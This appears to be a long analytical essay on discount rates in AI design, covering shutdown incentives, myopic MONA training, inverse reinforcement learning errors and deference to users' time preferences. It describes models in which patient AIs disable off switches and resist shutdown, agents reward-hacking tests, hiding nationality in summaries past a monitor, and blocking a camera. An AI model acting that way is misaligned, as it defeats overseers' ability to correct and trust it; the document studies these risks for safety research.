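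Consistency is therefore a reason to keep a person's hyperbolic discounting out of the AI's own goals, but the AI can still use it to predict what that person will do. Consistency also doesn't determine how steeply the AI should discount, since an exponential discounter with a high rate is as consistent as one with a low rate.

### Patience and shutdown

The safety argument for a short horizon concerns how heavily the AI discounts the future. A scheme to deceive people or escape their control takes time to set up, and its benefits come later. *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a forum post, gives the simplest version of the argument. If an AI's utility drops to zero at a set date, and the scheme would only benefit the AI after that date, then the scheme can only reduce the AI's total utility.

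In a simple model from Saklakov (2026), *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, the incentive to disable an off switch grows with patience. An AI earns one unit of reward per step while it runs, and people shut it down with probability p at each step. It can disable the switch and then run forever, but doing so takes one step, during which it earns nothing, and uses up C units of reward. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected total is 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), where γ is its discount factor. If it disables the switch, the total is γ/(1 − γ) − C. With γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, these totals are about 50 and 99 − C, so the AI gains by disabling the switch if C is below about 49. With γ = 0.95, C must be below about 2. With γ = 0.9, the AI does better to leave the switch alone even if C = 0, because the reward it would lose during that one step outweighs the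 benefit of avoiding shutdown. When C = 0, disabling the switch is better only if γ is above 1/(1 + √p), which is about 0.909 for p = 1%.

The model assumes that a takeover always works and that the AI cares only about its own reward, so the exact figures mean little. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved more generally that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up at an earlier step to influence whether people shut it down at a later one. Suppose an agent's goal is to discover facts. It can find 50 today and then be shut down, or spend today preventing the shutdown and find 101 tomorrow. The second option is better for any γ above 0.495. With γ = 0.9, the agent would give up as many as 90 facts today to prevent the shutdown. An agent that would rather stop than continue will likewise give something up to bring about its own shutdown.

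A γ of 0.495 is already too low for most useful work, since an agent that impatient would rarely work toward a later result. Thornley considers deliberately impatient agents promising, but notes that any added patience that makes an agent more useful also makes it willing to give up more to avoid shutdown. The approach works only if designers can ensure that interfering with the switch would actually require the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

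Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from such theorems. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks. The request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and an AI that gives any weight to human wishes has a reason to comply. Thorstad is criticising a companion theorem of Thornley's, but his objection applies here too, because an agent that cares about requests does more than count facts. Thornley replies that nobody can yet check whether a trained respect for shutdown is general and strong enough, and that a patient agent will give up more to find a way round it.

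Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that depends on patience. In their setup, an agent in a new situation can shut down or carry on. They take any reward function that favours shutting down and swap the reward for being off with the reward for some state that the agent can keep returning to. If γ is high enough, the swapped version favours carrying on. There can be many such states, each giving another reward function that favours carrying on, so they conclude that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. But this assumes that training makes all these reward functions equally likely. Thorstad replies that a model trained not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino garden snake just because it has never seen an albino before.

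If an AI does care mainly about its own later rewards, copying a human discount rate offers almost no protection. A man who discounts at 20% a year is impatient by the standards of most governments and banks, but his daily discount factor is 0.9995. In Saklakov's model, an AI with that factor and a 1% daily chance of shutdown would give up about 1,900 days' worth of reward to disable the switch. The man's factor would fall below the dividing line of 0.909 a day only if he valued a reward a month away at less than 6% of an immediate one. Under the safety argument, an AI would therefore need a far steeper discount rate than nearly anyone it might serve.

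### Training with a short horizon

An agent that looks only one step ahead would be useless for most jobs unless someone else looked further. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose that a human or AI overseer do this. The agent's γ is in effect zero, and each action earns its immediate reward plus a score for how useful the overseer expects it to be later. The agent can still learn the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why that step is a good idea.

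The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code, then wrote the code, and was rewarded when the code passed those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. With one-step training, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate tests.

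In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them from its summaries. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. The model trained one step at a time did not learn to do this, because the decision stage did not affect the summary's score in training.

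The third setting was a grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon in this setting, and the agent blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from their published data that ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, while one-step training led to no hacking and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases.

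These results depend on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the outcome after a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the hidden signals came back. Approval has to rest on an overseer's predictions, because using real outcomes restores the long-term incentive. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid world with one that had learned from examples. No hacking appeared, but the best version behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained that version for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the low figure may be due more to short training than to the learned overseer.

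A model trained with a short horizon can still be far-sighted. Training one step at a time removes one incentive for long schemes, but it does not remove far-sighted aims the model may have picked up elsewhere, for example from a character its developers gave it. Nor does it prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user or misleading the overseer. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

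### What a short horizon costs

The obvious drawback is worse performance on work that needs long plans. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a naive version of short-horizon training could produce agents that can't plan for the long term at all, and says more experiments are needed on the trade-off between safety and performance.

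A short horizon can also make an agent reckless. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) examines agents that have a limited budget and a shorter horizon than the people they work for. Suppose a safe action earns 1 per round, while a risky one earns 1.5 but has a 1% chance of using up the budget and ending all further earnings. With 20 rounds to go, the agent would lose perhaps 20 or 30 units if the budget ran out, so the expected loss is 0.2 or 0.3, which is less than the extra 0.5 from the risky action. With 200 rounds to go, the expected loss is at least 2. An agent that looks only 20 rounds ahead therefore takes the risky action, even when its principal needs the budget to last for 200. Its short horizon is also why it has little to lose from being shut down.

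An agent with a short horizon also has no reason to give a short horizon to the programs it creates. If it has one day to finish a job, and a far-sighted helper program would finish it fastest, the agent gains nothing by restricting how far ahead the helper plans, because what the helper does next month falls outside the agent's horizon. Designers would need separate limits on what the agent may build.

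Steep discounting can let an absurd possibility determine what an agent does. Stuart Armstrong's post *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* describes an agent that discounts at 10% a year from a fixed starting date and thinks there is a 0.1% chance that time travel is possible. After about 70 years, the present has about a thousandth of the weight of the starting date. A 0.1% chance of going back to act then is worth as much to the agent as the certainty of acting now, so its best plan from that point on may be to look for a time machine. Armstrong notes that some proposed designs discount by 90% per second and would reach that point in three seconds.

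Readers objected that 0.1% is far too high, and that a huge prize justifies an hour of physics only if the hour improves the chance of winning it. The second objection is better, because making the probability 100 orders of magnitude smaller would delay the problem by only about 2,200 years at a discount rate of 10% a year, or 100 seconds at 90% a second. Armstrong's remedy is to keep resetting the agent's preferences so that they give the past little or no weight, though he concedes that the agent could avoid this by building other agents. The problem comes from giving past dates more weight than the present, and a designer can avoid it by counting only future rewards.

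It may be possible to keep an agent patient and still make it indifferent to its own survival. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to collect as much as they can in whatever time they have, but to choose at random between a shorter and a longer run. In simple grid worlds, the agents learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that if pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five, such an agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Unlike an impatient agent, though, it plans all five steps properly when it gets them.

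Training an AI on an overseer's approval could be another way to combine safety with a person's own discount rate. The overseer has to judge how much a later benefit is worth, and could discount it at the principal's rate. If the principal discounts at 5% a year, the overseer could score enrolling him in a course by counting next year's benefit at about 95% of its value, while γ in the training itself stays at zero. The AI's recommendations would then reflect his time preference without the AI being trained to pursue later rewards of its own.

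## What goes wrong when inference and action use different rates

Suppose impatience is the true explanation for why the woman accepts a colleague's task 27% of the time. The work takes effort c = 4, the benefit b = 6 arrives one step later, and her γ is 0.5, so her log-odds of accepting are −4 + 0.5 × 6 = −1.

Suppose the designer of her assistant knows that the benefit is worth 6 to her, but not how unpleasant she finds the work. If he assumes a γ of 0.9, he must infer a cost of 0.9 × 6 + 1 = 6.4 to explain why she so often declines. The mistake doesn't show while the AI also acts on 0.9, because −6.4 + 5.4 is again −1 and the AI accepts as often as she would. But if the colleague offers to deliver the benefit on the day of the work, discounting no longer matters. Her log-odds of accepting rise to −4 + 6 = +2, so she would accept 88% of the time. The AI calculates −6.4 + 6 = −0.4 and will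 probably refuse, because the inferred cost counts her impatience as dislike of the work.

Now suppose the AI correctly estimates the cost and benefit to her when each occurs, but still acts on 0.9. For the ordinary offer it calculates −4 + 5.4 = +1.4, so it signs her up for a task she usually declines. It differs from her only in giving the later benefit more weight.

Smaller errors do less damage here. If the designer had assumed 0.55 instead of 0.9, he would have inferred a cost of 4.3, and the AI's log-odds for the immediate benefit would have been +1.7 instead of +2. But this depends on the designer knowing the value of the benefit.

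### Reward changes that leave behaviour untouched

If the designer assumes a discount factor γ of 0.9 and does not know b, every pair of values for b and c with c = 0.9b + 1 fits her behaviour. Moving from one such pair to another is an example of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. Potential shaping assigns an arbitrary number Φ to each situation and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′.

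In the woman's case, let Φ be x once she has accepted the task and zero at all other times. The reward for accepting rises by γx, and the reward for the step after it falls by x. At the moment of the offer, these two changes together are worth γx − γx = 0 to her. After she has accepted, every option is worse by x, so she has no reason to choose differently then either.

Potential shaping works like a loan at an interest rate equal to the person's own discount rate. Suppose a man with a yearly discount factor of 0.8 can have 800 units of reward now if he gives up 1,000 in a year. The two are worth the same to him, so attaching this loan to one of his options changes none of his choices, and an observer can't tell whether it is there. Someone with a factor of 0.9 values the repayment at 900, so he loses 100 by taking the loan and might well choose differently. Someone with a factor of 0.81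 loses only 10, but would lose 1,000 if the loan were a hundred times larger. Even a tiny difference between two discount factors can therefore lead to a large loss if the loan is big enough, and an observer can't infer a limit on its size from the man's behaviour.

### No guarantee, however small the error

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used potential shaping to study what happens when an IRL program assumes the wrong γ. They call a behavioural model robust to a mistake if every reward function the program might infer has the same best policies as the true one. They proved that none of the standard models, with or without random slips, is robust to any error in γ, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

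The woman's example shows why. Suppose the designer assumes a γ of 0.51 when the true value is 0.5. One pair that fits her behaviour is b = −400 and c = −203, which would mean that she loves the work and suffers greatly afterwards. At 0.51, these rewards give log-odds of 203 − 204 = −1, exactly as observed. At her true γ of 0.5, they give 203 − 200 = +3, which makes accepting the better choice, although declining is better under her true rewards. If the designer had assumed 0.9, b = −10 and c = −8 would have given the same two log-odds. A smaller error in γ needs more extreme rewards to cause this reversal, but the theorem allows rewards of any size.

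This test is pass or fail, so a program that gets one trivial choice wrong fails as badly as one that gets everything wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures how far apart two reward functions are. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a random guess would typically be about 0.5 from the true one. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on how much a person could lose in the worst case if an AI acted on one reward function instead of the other.

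With this measure, they proved that if the assumed γ differs at all from the true one, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5. The argument again uses loans. A huge loan and the same loan in reverse give two reward functions that fit the observed behaviour equally well at the assumed γ. At another γ, the loans outweigh everything else and the two functions rank policies in nearly opposite orders, so they are almost 1 apart. The true reward function can't be much closer than 0.5 to both, and the program might return either. The bound also holds when the answer is judged at the assumed γ. In that case, two people with nearly opposite rewards can behave identically, and the program must give the same answer for both.

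Misjudging how often the woman slips at random is a less serious mistake. The designer then multiplies all her rewards by the same number, so their ranking of policies stays the same. But the bound of 0.5 also applies if he is wrong about the effects of her actions, such as how likely the benefit is to arrive.

### Acting at a rate the person does not use

Inferring a person's γ correctly isn't enough if the AI then acts on a different one. Skalse and Abate (2023) note that the standard models can't guarantee that the inferred rewards will give the right optimal policies at a new γ, even if the behavioural model is correct. Suppose the designer knows that the woman's γ is 0.5, but knows neither c nor b. He can infer from her behaviour that c = 0.5b + 1. At a γ of 0.9, accepting is worth 0.9b − c = 0.4b − 1, which is positive only if b is above 2.5. If b = 6 and c = 4, a patient AI should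 accept. If b = 2 and c = 2, it should decline. She accepts 27% of the time in both cases, so her choices don't show what a more patient version of her would do.

The same is true of people who don't discount exponentially. The naive woman at the gym had hyperbolic weights that gave her log-odds of +1 for buying a membership and −1 for exercising. Another naive woman enjoys owning a membership (+1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets nothing from it later, so she buys one planning to go straight home. Her log-odds are the same as the first woman's, and their attendance records would look the same. An AI that plans for them with a γ of 0.9 should send the second woman home but the first to exercise, because her later benefit of 30 is discounted to 27, which still outweighs the effort of 16.

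Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist for naive, sophisticated and resolute planners who sometimes make mistakes. They assume that the environment always ends within a fixed number of steps and that people's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one situation before the end. If the person's discount function and the AI's γ give different weights to a reward one step away, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies at the AI's γ. In the gym example, those weights are 0.5 and 0.9.

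Setting the AI's γ to 0.5 would make the weights match at one step. Both women should then go home once they are at the gym, because exercising is worth −1 to each. But the weights would still differ at two steps (1/3 and 1/4), and this affects whether to buy a membership. At a γ of 0.5, the first woman should not buy one, while the second should. A companion theorem covers such cases. If two discount functions differ at any delay that can occur, then in at least one environment behaviour under one does not determine what to do under the other.

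Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL alone can be insufficient to describe the preferences of people who discount in this way. The theorems assume that all the data come from one environment, so an observer could still learn more by changing the environment, for instance by offering the women a membership that doesn't allow exercise, which only the second woman would want.

### What the worst cases leave open

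These theorems show that an IRL program could go badly wrong, not that it usually will. No sensible designer would believe that the woman values the consequences of a small task at −400. If he knows b lies between 0 and 10, assuming a γ of 0.51 instead of 0.5 can change the log-odds he calculates at her true γ by at most 0.1, so the advice would be wrong only if the choice were already very close.

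In 2023 Skalse and Abate expected similar discount factors to lead to similar best policies, and in 2024 they pointed out that a single counterexample is enough to make a model fail their test. Restricting the possible rewards may remove all the counterexamples. In the extreme case where only one step in the whole environment carries a reward, γ no longer affects which policies are best, so an error in it does no harm. But a restriction helps only if the person's real reward function satisfies it. Otherwise, the restriction is itself a misspecification.

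The standard is also so strict that the usual models fail it even when γ is exactly right. Someone who accepts an offer 50.1% of the time and someone who accepts it 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences, and a small error in the observed frequencies would make one look like the other. The bound therefore does not contradict the more reassuring result from Hong and colleagues, who put an upper limit on the squared error in the inferred rewards. Rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 are very close by their measure but lead to opposite choices. If the woman is nearly indifferent, though, the wrong choice leaves her almost as well off as the right one.

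For less extreme cases, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites simulations by Chan and colleagues in which more accurate behavioural models led to smaller errors. This is to be expected if most rewards are nothing like the ones in the counterexamples. But the simulations provide little evidence about how often a realistic error in γ would lead to bad advice.

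### When a wrong γ works better

In some experiments, IRL programs did better with the wrong γ than with the right one. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu used simulated experts with a known γ of 0.99 in four kinds of grid world (*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). In two, the expert had to reach a few rewarding squares in a grid of 100 or 225 squares. In the other two, rewards depended on nearby objects. The program used the expert's actions in some of the squares to infer a reward function at a chosen γ, then planned with that same γ. Xu and colleagues counted the squares where its plan differed from the expert's.

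For both IRL methods tested, the best γ was below 0.99 in all four kinds of world and with every amount of data. When there were few demonstrations, errors usually fell as γ rose, then increased sharply. The best γ was high when data were very scarce, because looking ahead helped the program guess what to do in squares it had not seen. It dropped with a moderate amount of data, then rose slowly as the data increased further.

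Their explanation is overfitting, which means fitting accidental features of a small sample. They prove an upper limit on how much value the program's plan loses compared with the expert's, judged by the expert's own rewards and discount factor γ₀:

loss ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² × √(log(SM/2p)/2N) + R(γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

Here γ is the factor the program uses, R is the largest possible reward per step, S is the number of situations and N is the number of observed choices. M is the number of different policies that could be best at that γ, and p is the chance that the limit fails. The first term comes from having too few demonstrations, and it grows with γ and shrinks as N increases. The second comes from planning with too low a γ, and disappears when γ equals γ₀. With little data, the best compromise can therefore be a γ below the true one.

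The formula explains the direction of the effect, but it is far too loose to use for choosing γ. With γ₀ = 0.99, no plan can lose more than 100R, yet at γ = 0.9 the second term alone is 90R. At γ = 0.99, in a grid of 100 squares and allowing a 5% chance of failure, the first term falls below 100R only after more than 100,000 observed choices.

Xu and colleagues argue that M grows with γ, from a single policy at γ = 0 to a huge number as γ approaches 1. But M starts at one only if all the possible reward functions agree about which action gives the highest immediate reward. If they can disagree, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation could already be best at γ = 0, so M can't grow. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² would still favour a lower γ, but the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

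These results are compatible with those of Skalse and Abate, who asked whether unlimited data guarantee the right reward function when γ is wrong. Xu and colleagues asked which γ best predicts an expert's choices from limited data in an unchanged environment. They also used the same γ for inference and planning, so errors in the rewards could compensate for errors in γ. Similarly, the designer who inferred a cost of 6.4 still predicted that the woman would accept 27% of the time. His mistake appeared only when the timing of the benefit changed, and Xu and colleagues did not test such changes.

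One of their own findings suggests caution about such changes. With plenty of data, one of the two IRL methods made few errors even at a very low γ, because it could copy what the expert did in each square. A program can copy someone's choices without learning why she makes them. If the woman's assistant had a γ of zero, it could assign a reward of −1 to accepting and match her choices perfectly, but it would not have learned that she would welcome an earlier benefit.

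Xu and colleagues recommend choosing γ by cross-validation. For each of 20 values of γ, they inferred rewards from 80% of the demonstrations, then kept the value that best predicted the other 20%. This worked almost as well as choosing γ with full knowledge of the expert's policy. However, the chosen γ makes predictions more accurate and doesn't measure patience. The experts' own discount factor was always 0.99, while the best γ for inference rose and fell with the amount of data. A designer who used the chosen γ as a person's discount factor when planning that person's savings would be mistaking a shortage of data for impatience.

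### Learning from comparisons

Most language models learn from people's judgements rather than from watching them act. In this training, people compare two examples of behaviour, a program infers a reward function from their preferences, and the AI then learns to earn that reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) advise designers to use the same discounting that people used when they made the comparisons, both to infer the rewards and to train the AI's policy. If the designer picks a different discount factor γ, the program will still fit rewards to the comparisons as well as it can, but the best policies under those rewards may differ from the best policies under the person's own rewards and discounting.

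They are also sceptical about fixing γ below 1 during inference, because people generally don't discount exponentially unless they are trained to, for example in finance. They suggest that methods for hyperbolic discounting may suit human data. They call this advice speculative, and their main experiments used tasks without discounting. But the advice fits the theorems, because keeping one discount function throughout avoids the switch between functions that Skalse and Abate found unreliable.

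The advice is hard to follow for language models because comparisons of single replies don't contain enough information to infer the discount factor γ. The usual model of these judgements assumes that people prefer the example with the larger sum of rewards, where a reward t steps into the example has weight γᵗ. When Knox and colleagues wrote, the best-known projects treated each reply as a single step. Its only reward has weight γ⁰ = 1, so γ disappears from the formula and every value of γ fits the comparisons equally well.

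A person who compares two replies may take their future effects into account. Suppose a student asks for help with a problem, and one reply gives the answer while the other teaches the method. A rater who prefers the second reply probably cares about the student's next exam. If so, the reply's score already includes the weight the rater gives to the future. An agent that adds the discounted value of the exam result to that score counts the benefit of teaching twice.

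Knox and colleagues propose a different model, in which people judge how far each action falls short of the best one available. The best action depends on later consequences, so these judgements depend on γ even for a single step. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind would identify a reward function and a γ that together give the correct optimal policies. They also found that this model predicted the preferences of 50 people in a delivery game better than the usual model did. But the proof covers the reward function and γ only as a pair. The inferred γ could be wrong, with rewards that compensate for the error, so the result does not justify keeping the rewards and replacing γ with another value.

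### Three designs

A designer can use one fixed rate for both inference and action, use the person's rate for both, or infer preferences at the person's rate and act on his own. For the woman with the task, the designs lead to the following chances of accepting, if the designer knows that b is 6 and, where he uses her γ, has measured it correctly:

| | Benefit at once | One step later (as observed) | Two steps later |
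|---|---|---|---|
| The woman herself | 88% | 27% | 8% |
| 0.9 for inference and action | 40% | 27% | 18% |
| 0.5 for inference and action | 88% | 27% | 8% |
| 0.5 for inference, 0.9 for action | 88% | 80% | 70% |

**The fixed rate** does not require measuring her patience. The AI matches her in familiar circumstances and responds correctly if the work becomes easier. But it is too reluctant when the benefit comes sooner than usual and too willing when it comes later. A fixed rate is therefore good enough for an assistant that handles the same routine requests, but a poor choice for one that reschedules her work or compares savings plans, because those tasks involve changes in timing.

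Using **her own rate throughout** gives the right answer at every delay, but only because the designer also knows b. If he knew only her γ and her choices, the log-odds for an immediate benefit would be 0.5b − 1, which could be positive or negative. In familiar circumstances he would not need b, because all the reward functions that fit her choices give the same advice. If she discounts hyperbolically, her rate varies with the delay, and an AI that acts on it inherits her preference reversals. Training may also be an obstacle. Knox and colleagues note that current large-scale learning methods need a lower γ than the task's true γ, though they expect this to be temporary.

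**Using her rate for inference and the designer's for action** is the only one of the three options that departs from her choices in the familiar case. It also needs the most information, because the AI must know what she wants in enough detail to predict what she would choose if she were more patient, and her behaviour does not reveal this. But it lets the designer keep a time-consistent or deliberately short-sighted planner without assuming that she plans that way.

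A fourth combination could come about by accident. Suppose a designer leaves the inference program at its usual γ of 0.9, then measures the woman's patience and sets the planner to 0.5 out of respect for her wishes. The AI puts her dislike of the work at 6.4 and halves the benefit to 3, so its log-odds of accepting are −6.4 + 3 = −3.4. It accepts 3% of the time, against her 27%, because it counts her impatience twice, first as dislike of the work and again as a discount on the benefit.

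A designer who wants the AI to act on a different rate can check how much its advice depends on the values he is unsure of. If b is 6 and the AI acts on 0.9, it will favour accepting for any estimate of the woman's γ below about 0.73, so a rough estimate of γ would be enough. If her γ is known to be 0.5, it will favour accepting whenever b is above 2.5, and she could probably tell it in one conversation whether b is that high. If the plausible values fall on both sides of such a threshold, the AI can't tell from her behaviour whether a more patient version of her would want the task, and it would do better to ask her before signing her up.

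## Arguments for and against adopting a principal's time preferences

If an assistant uses a discount factor γ of 0.9 instead of the woman's own 0.5, it accepts her colleague's task far more often than she would, and its designer owes her an explanation. If it uses 0.5, the designer may owe her a different explanation next week, when she would have liked the benefit of a task the assistant turned down.

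### The case for deference

People employ agents to get what they want. A broker who dislikes a client's choice of shares may say so, but he still buys them. On this view, impatience is another taste for an agent to serve, and most economists treat it that way. Caplin and Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, quote Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz, who found it "hard to see why the revealed preference of individuals should be disregarded" in choices over time when economists accept it in choices between goods.

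Using another rate also looks like paternalism, which Robert Sugden's *Paternalism and entrepreneurship* describes as treating an adult as a child and oneself as her guardian, usually uninvited. It need not involve force. Sugden cites Julian Le Grand and Bill New, who call a government's intervention paternalistic if it aims to make up for someone's failure of judgement and to further her own good. An assistant that acts on 0.9 fits that description, because its designer thinks the woman gives later benefits too little weight and wants to help her. Le Grand and New think paternalism is sometimes justified, so calling the designer paternalistic doesn't by itself show that he is wrong.

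He might defend himself by pointing out that her impatience is hardly a considered judgement, since measured discount rates change with the wording of the question and the kind of reward. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, accepts that many preferences are unstable like this, but thinks people can still have good reason to want them satisfied. He imagines going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and passing a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks. He is thirsty but normally dislikes sweet drinks, so he hesitates before buying one. Suppose that he would have walked past if the cans had been on a lower shelf. His preference for the drink is then arbitrary and unstable, but he is glad that he could act on it, and that judgement remains stable after he thinks it over.

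Sugden accepts that people sometimes want to constrain themselves. For example, someone who likes a drink may support laws that stop him from making serious decisions while drunk. Christian Schubert's *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) objects that Sugden's standard assumes people reject every kind of self-constraint. Sugden replies that fewer people want such constraints than Schubert suggests.

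Sugden, though, values the opportunity to choose. An assistant that declines the task because it estimates her γ at 0.5 takes that opportunity away as much as one that accepts it at 0.9. His argument therefore supports asking her, and copying her rate only when there are too many small decisions to ask about.

Another argument for deference is that nobody has the authority to pick a better rate. Some behavioural economists reply that people's preferences conflict, so somebody has to overrule some of them anyway. Sugden (2008) contests this inference in *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism*. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he says that most of these economists implicitly assume an "inner rational agent", a consistent self hidden behind the inconsistent behaviour, and that psychology gives no grounds for believing in one. Armstrong and Mindermann's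 result also supports deference. If a person's behaviour can't show which parts of it are mistakes, the designer's 0.9 is partly his own opinion about how that person should live.

That opinion may also be convenient. Tyler Cowen, in *Caring about the Distant Future*, reports from informal polling that many people who want more government spending favor a very low discount rate because they think it supports that spending. A company that sells savings plans would similarly have reason to favor a low rate, and one that sells consumer credit would have reason to favor a high rate.

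But a designer who copies the woman's time preferences still has to choose. If she is patient about money and impatient about effort, he has to decide which of those preferences the assistant should copy, and for which decisions. The argument from authority shows that he should be modest about replacing her rate, but even when he copies a rate from her, he has helped select it.

### Whether lateness is a reason

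Opponents of deference often start from the idea that a reasonable person cares equally about every part of her life. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* traces this idea from Spinoza through Adam Smith to Henry Sidgwick, whose view Rawls adopted. Smith imagined an impartial spectator to whom a person's present and likely future situations look nearly the same.

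Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, examines a modern argument for this view, which he draws from the philosophers Derek Parfit and Meghan Sullivan. He imagines a man, Garfield, who hates having pain on Mondays. Garfield would rather have an operation on a Tuesday without anaesthetic than on a Monday with it, although pain feels the same to him on both days. According to the argument, a rational person's preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences, meaning those that give no reason to prefer one thing to another. The day of the week gives no such reason, so Garfield is irrational. Podgorski thinks this argument plausibly extends to people who care how soon something happens. An hour of tedious work is as tedious next week as today, so the delay alone would be no reason to prefer doing it next week.

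The best-known reply is David Hume's view that basic preferences need no reasons. He thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater". If he was right, rationality requires only that a person's preferences be consistent with each other, and an exponential discounter with a γ of 0.5 meets that requirement.

Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla usually enjoys the taste more, which is a reason for the preference, so the example doesn't show that Hume is right that preferences need no reasons. Impatience is harder to defend this way, since the later benefit will be just as enjoyable when it comes. But a parent who cares more about his own child's pain than a stranger's isn't obviously irrational, although the pain may feel the same. If it can matter whose pain it is, perhaps it can also matter when it happens. Podgorski leaves the dispute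 with Hume open and finds serious weaknesses in most of the arguments on both sides.

Designers could instead appeal to results. *Do time-biases promote or frustrate wellbeing?* explains that people associate a preference for sooner rewards with impulsiveness, poor health and money trouble, which is partly why philosophers have called it irrational. These associations are weak evidence that impatience causes the problems. A shortage of cash may explain many of the American soldiers' lump-sum choices and can also make a person's later life worse, and raising his γ would not relieve that shortage.

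Even conclusive proof that the woman's impatience is a mistake would not entitle her assistant to overrule her. When people choose a bad holiday, their friends normally argue with them instead of cancelling the booking. The assistant could likewise tell her that she will probably be glad of the benefit next week, and then let her decide.

### Whether the later person is the same person

One can also defend impatience by accepting that preferences need reasons and trying to give one. Shane Frederick, in *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity*, discusses philosophers who deny that a person has a lasting self to which her future well-being belongs. In their view, the stages of one life are as separate as different people. If she may care less about a stranger than about herself, she may also care less about her future self in forty years, who will share few of her memories and plans.

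How much discounting this would justify depends on how quickly a person's ties to her future self weaken, a question Frederick has studied. If the ties weaken by the same proportion each year and are half as strong after thirty years, they would justify a discount rate of about 2.3% a year. That rate might excuse some neglect of a pension, but it could not explain the β of 0.7 that experimenters have found for tedious work. Weakening ties could explain that figure only if people lost 30% of them overnight.

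The argument also weakens the case for deference. If the woman's later self is like another person, a debt she runs up now falls on somebody who never agreed to it. Parfit himself concluded that great imprudence is morally wrong for this reason. She can't easily say that her later self is almost a stranger and also that her borrowing concerns only her.

### Giving later viewpoints a say

Caplin and Leahy argue for more patience without calling anyone irrational. They point out that people discount the past as well as the future. For example, most people would rather have finished an unpleasant job last week than have to do it this evening. A person's choices therefore show how she weighs the different parts of her life today, and she will weigh them differently by next year.

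Suppose a person has two years left to live and a yearly discount factor γ of 0.9. In the first year, she gives the first year's enjoyment a weight of 1 and the second year's a weight of 0.9. In the second year, she gives the second year's enjoyment a weight of 1 and the first year's a weight of w. If a planner weights her two viewpoints equally and adds them, the total weight is 1 + w for the first year's enjoyment and 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 for the second year's.

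If she discounts the past as much as the future, w is 0.9, both totals are 1.9, and the planner does not discount at all. If she does not care about the past, w is 0 and the planner gives later enjoyment nearly twice the weight of earlier enjoyment. The planner agrees with her first-year choice only if w is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which would mean she cares more about last year's enjoyment than about this year's. If she felt that way throughout her life, at thirty she would care 17 times as much about an apple she ate at three as about one she could eat now.

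Caplin and Leahy call the usual practice of following today's choices a "dictatorship of the present". They conclude that a benevolent planner will generally be more patient than the person being planned for, and they think this is not paternalistic because the planner relies only on that person's own preferences at different dates. Arthur Pigou made a similar point in 1929, arguing that a man who has to wait a year for a pleasure is disappointed this year but will be pleased next year that it did not come earlier.

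The method gives odd results. If a plan covers three years, and a year's weight is multiplied by 0.9 for each year that separates it from the viewpoint in either direction, the first and last years each get a total weight of 2.71. The middle year gets 2.8, only because it is close to more of the viewpoints. The method also counts attitudes that may be biased. A man can be relieved that a dull lecture is over without thinking that his boredom an hour ago didn't matter. Anyone who rejects impatience about the future as arbitrary should reject indifference to the past for the same reason, and then neither attitude should affect the plan.

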